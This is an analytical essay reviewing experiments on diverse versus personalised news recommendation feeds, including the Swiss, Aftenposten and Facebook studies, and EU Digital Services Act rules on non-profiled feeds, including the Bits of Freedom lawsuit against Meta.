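The most direct test with real readers took place in Switzerland. For *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), Heitz, Lischka and colleagues built an app that collected articles from six German-language outlets with different politics. They assigned participants to a chronological feed (88 people in the final sample), a narrow feed that matched their politics (35), or a diverse feed that covered the whole political range with slightly more from the centre (28).

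To label an article, the software averaged the political positions of the people who spent more than ten seconds reading it. A like tripled a reader's influence on the average, and a dislike removed it. The chronological group was large because its members read new articles first. At least five of them had to read an article before the software could recommend it to the other groups. This is a sensible answer to the cold-start problem, although an article that fewer than five of them read could never reach anyone else.

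People did read the more varied news. On average, the political distance between readers and the articles they read was 0.21 in the narrow group, 0.35 in the chronological group and 0.43 in the diverse group. Yet the three groups gave similar answers when asked how diverse the news was.

Participants also found the app about equally useful across groups. They rated statements about it, such as that its news helped them understand society, and the overall average was 3.71 out of 5, with no significant difference between groups. But with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point.

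The groups also used the app for similar amounts of time, but this isn't good evidence that diverse news kept readers. Heitz and colleagues recruited 265 people and, with three exceptions, kept only those who used the app for at least three hours. If they assigned a fifth of the recruits to each recommended feed, as planned, each group began with about 53 people. The final sample includes 35 people from the narrow-feed group and 28 from the diverse-feed group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results would leave out anyone who quit early because of the diverse feed.

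The group shown diverse news was more likely to agree with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views". Heitz and colleagues report that the effect was strongest among conservatives, but their statistical model predicts the opposite effect for the most liberal reader. Compared with the chronological feed, it predicts tolerance 1.4 points higher for the most conservative reader, 0.2 points higher for one in the middle and 1.1 points lower for the most liberal. Estimates for the extremes are uncertain in a group of 28, but the model doesn't support a claim that diverse news makes everyone more tolerant.

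The app also hid which outlet had published each story, so readers couldn't reject a story for coming from an outlet they didn't know. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would accept more unfamiliar sources.

### Personalising a fifth of the score

Limiting personalisation is a more cautious approach. In the Aftenposten experiment, a personal score counted for 20% of the ranking, and the newspaper also measured how readers responded.

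| Measure | Existing ranking | With 20% personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Articles displayed per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Articles clicked per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Share of displayed articles clicked | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Time spent per click | 103 seconds | 105 seconds |

Holzleitner and colleagues emphasise the higher click rate, but the number of clicks rose by only 1%. About nine-tenths of the increase in the rate came from people scrolling past fewer articles. This still suggests they found what they wanted with less effort. The proportion of clicks that readers quickly abandoned stayed at 1.5%, so the personalised articles don't seem to have been clickbait.

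Local news lost space, however. The Oslo section fell from third to eighth among the most displayed sections, and politics fell from ninth to outside the top ten. Debate and commentary moved up. A feed can therefore spread its space more evenly across sections while giving less to local reporting. A publisher that considers local news part of its mission would need to set a separate minimum for it.

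The experiment compared a little personalisation with none. Aftenposten would also need to test a feed with much more personalisation to find out how much diversity the 20% limit protects. The researchers treated engagement as a sign that subscribers would stay, but they didn't measure cancellations. Aftenposten kept the system after the test, which at least suggests the newspaper was satisfied with it.

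### Do people prefer a friendlier feed?

If readers prefer a service that takes their side, a company has a commercial reason to avoid balance. For *Effects of partisan personalization in a news portal experiment*, Bryanov, Watson and colleagues (2020) gave some American participants extra articles from sources that supported their preferred party. In *Study sheds light on how online news algorithms can skew your picture*, Dolan (2020) reports that 2,343 people used the researchers' mobile app for 12 days.

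People with the friendlier feed spent more time scrolling and rated the app more reliable and comprehensive, but they didn't click on more articles. They also paid less attention to mainstream sources. The effects were nearly identical on the political left and right.

So a platform could gain readers' time and goodwill by under-serving mainstream news. Bryanov told Dolan that aggregators still show mostly mainstream sources because committed partisans are a small minority and most people prefer reputable publications. Mainstream sources may have received less attention simply because the extra partisan articles left less room for them.

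Readers seem to mind unfamiliar subjects less than politics they disagree with. Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025), in *More of the Same? A Longitudinal Evaluation*, had participants save articles they liked, then gave them a personalised feed two days later. One group's feed had 70% articles similar to the saved ones and 30% different ones, and the other group's feed had the reverse. The 166 people who finished were about equally satisfied with the articles they chose, at 4.15 out of 5 with the familiar feed and 4.34 with the unfamiliar one.

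Clicks per person, however, fell from 5.9 to 5.5 with the familiar feed and from 5.8 to 4.1 with the unfamiliar one. The paper calls the difference between these declines non-significant, but its p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. People may well choose less from an unfamiliar feed and still be happy with what they choose. A company that judged the feed by clicks alone would probably reject it.

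### Could opposing views provoke people?

More exposure to the other side might harden people's opinions. In a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the opposing political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

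*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter experiment with Levy's Facebook experiment, in which subscribing to opposing outlets slightly reduced hostility towards the other party. The Twitter account reposted politicians and commentators as well as news organisations, and people may find a politician's attack more provoking than a news report. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they can't show that the choice of sources explains the different results.

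*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a larger experiment, in which researchers reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 American users around the 2020 election. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. Eight measures of their attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, extreme opinions and belief in false claims, did not detectably change.

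This makes a general backlash unlikely at that level of exposure. It also suggests designers shouldn't promise that a fairer feed will reduce polarisation. A feed might misrepresent a viewpoint even if correcting the feed changes nobody's mind.

The risk of provoking readers probably depends on which opposing items the feed selects. Engagement ranking tends to pick angry ones, so raising the other side's share alone could expose readers to more insults. Milli and colleagues favoured non-hostile tweets among those that readers wanted equally, which reduced hostility without giving readers' own side more space. A re-ranking program could use a similar rule.

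### Unread stories and unreliable outlets

Readers sometimes open the articles a fairer feed adds, which partly answers another objection, that they will ignore them. The Swiss readers opened articles further from their own politics when the app offered them, and Levy's participants read news from opposing outlets that Facebook displayed. The clicks in the unfamiliar feed do give the objection some support. Some stories will still go unread, but showing them gives their publishers a chance to attract readers and gives the recommender evidence it would otherwise lack.

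The worry about unreliable outlets is harder to answer from these tests, because the researchers mostly used established news organisations. The earlier comparison of traffic and reliability scores showed that popularity can't replace a reliability check. A service could instead check outlets against a published standard before it sets exposure targets.

The reliability check can considerably change each view's target share. Suppose view A accounts for 60 of the 100 stories in the pool and view B for the other 40. If five of view A's stories and 15 of view B's fail the check, view B has 25 of the remaining 80, and its proportional share drops from 40% to about 31%. Whoever sets the reliability standard therefore helps decide how much space each side gets, so the standard needs as much scrutiny as the ranking. New outlets would also need a way to qualify before they have a long record.

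### Letting readers decide

A diversity target can override what readers want. Someone who uses a news app for football and local weather may reasonably object to being shown an argument about immigration every day. Supporters of such targets can reply that every ranking reflects somebody's choices, including one that maximises clicks. That is a reason to question the existing feed, but it doesn't justify a company imposing a different one without telling readers. The Swiss participants didn't know that software was selecting their news. Giving readers control over what their feed shows avoids some of this problem.

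*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* tested user controls over news recommendations between September and December 2021. The researchers used 40,000 articles from 41 American sources. Of the 146 participants, 44 failed attention checks, leaving 102. Everyone answered questions about 11 political topics and then voted for or against 30 recommended articles. Half could also use sliders to choose how much they saw about each topic and how liberal or conservative the coverage should be.

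The recommender gave 40% of the weight to its prediction that a reader would like an article and 60% to how well the article matched the reader's stated interests and politics. When a reader moved a slider, the software adjusted that 60% and ranked the articles again. The table shows how the 200 highest-ranked articles changed during the session. Extremeness runs from 0 (centrist) to 2 (the most partisan ratings), and variety runs from 0 to 1.

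| Change during the session | Sliders and votes | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, all readers | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Extremeness, mildest third at the start | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Extremeness, middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Extremeness, most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| Political variety, all readers | −0.17 | −0.16 |

People with fairly extreme feeds used the sliders to make them milder, while those with mild feeds tended to make them somewhat more extreme. Variety fell about equally with and without sliders. A feed can become milder and less varied at the same time. For example, if a feed contains equal numbers of articles at all five political ratings and the reader asks for only centrist articles, extremeness and variety both fall to zero.

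The sliders' design may have contributed. A reader could ask for an average position on taxes, but not for both liberal and conservative articles about taxes. Letting readers request several positions would suit someone who wants to follow an argument, though the researchers warn that it could make the interface overwhelming.

The evidence that sliders work better than votes alone is tentative. Several differences between the groups were significant at the usual 5% level, but none met the stricter threshold that allows for multiple tests. People with sliders also enjoyed the system less, although they felt they had learned more about how recommenders work.

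Showing participants a chart of the political ratings of the articles they had seen had a clearer effect. Those without sliders first agreed that the articles were diverse, but agreed much less after seeing the chart. They had been satisfied with the variety partly because they did not know what was in the feed.

Some people will use controls to keep the other side out. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes experiments in which automated accounts with different apparent politics followed Twitter users. As its title indicates, blocking accounts from the opposing side helped separate the two sides. Controls respect readers' wishes better than a compulsory target does, but they can't guarantee unpopular views a place in the feed.

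### The right to a feed without profiling

European law already gives readers some control over their feeds. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria and, if they offer a choice of ranking options, to make that choice directly and easily accessible.

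A Dutch lawsuit shows how much the design of the button for switching feeds matters. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 over Facebook and Instagram. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, Meta hid the alternative feed behind a logo and returned users to its own feed each time they opened the app. People who chose the alternative also lost direct access to features such as private messages.

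On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember users' choices. Meta had argued that the changes could take six to twelve months. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*). It also decided that a small downward arrow showed Instagram users clearly enough that they could switch feeds. The judges did not rule on the missing features, because Bits of Freedom had not made a specific claim about them. By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, but it planned to contest it in separate proceedings. It has since taken the case to the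 Dutch Supreme Court.

The order applies only in the Netherlands, and the European Commission had not issued detailed guidance on these controls when Fabbri wrote in July 2026. The Commission has acted on risks from recommenders other than unfair treatment of publishers or viewpoints. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding about harmful "rabbit holes".

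Article 38 lets people avoid a feed based on a profile of them, but the alternative doesn't have to be diverse, balanced or even chronological. A platform could show everyone the most popular posts in the country, which would remove personalisation but still give an unknown outlet almost no exposure. A chronological feed gives small accounts a better chance of being seen by their existing followers, but it doesn't introduce them to anyone new, and it favours accounts that post often.

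Users also have to choose the option, since the law allows a profiled feed to remain the default. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, 24% of X users had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. Fabbri asks whether Europeans will use greater control, and the Commission has sought outside experts to help find out how often people switch. The Dutch order requires Meta to remember a user's choice. If Meta released the figures, researchers could compare how many people chose and kept the alternative feed in the Netherlands with the numbers in neighbouring countries where Meta doesn't have to remember the choice.
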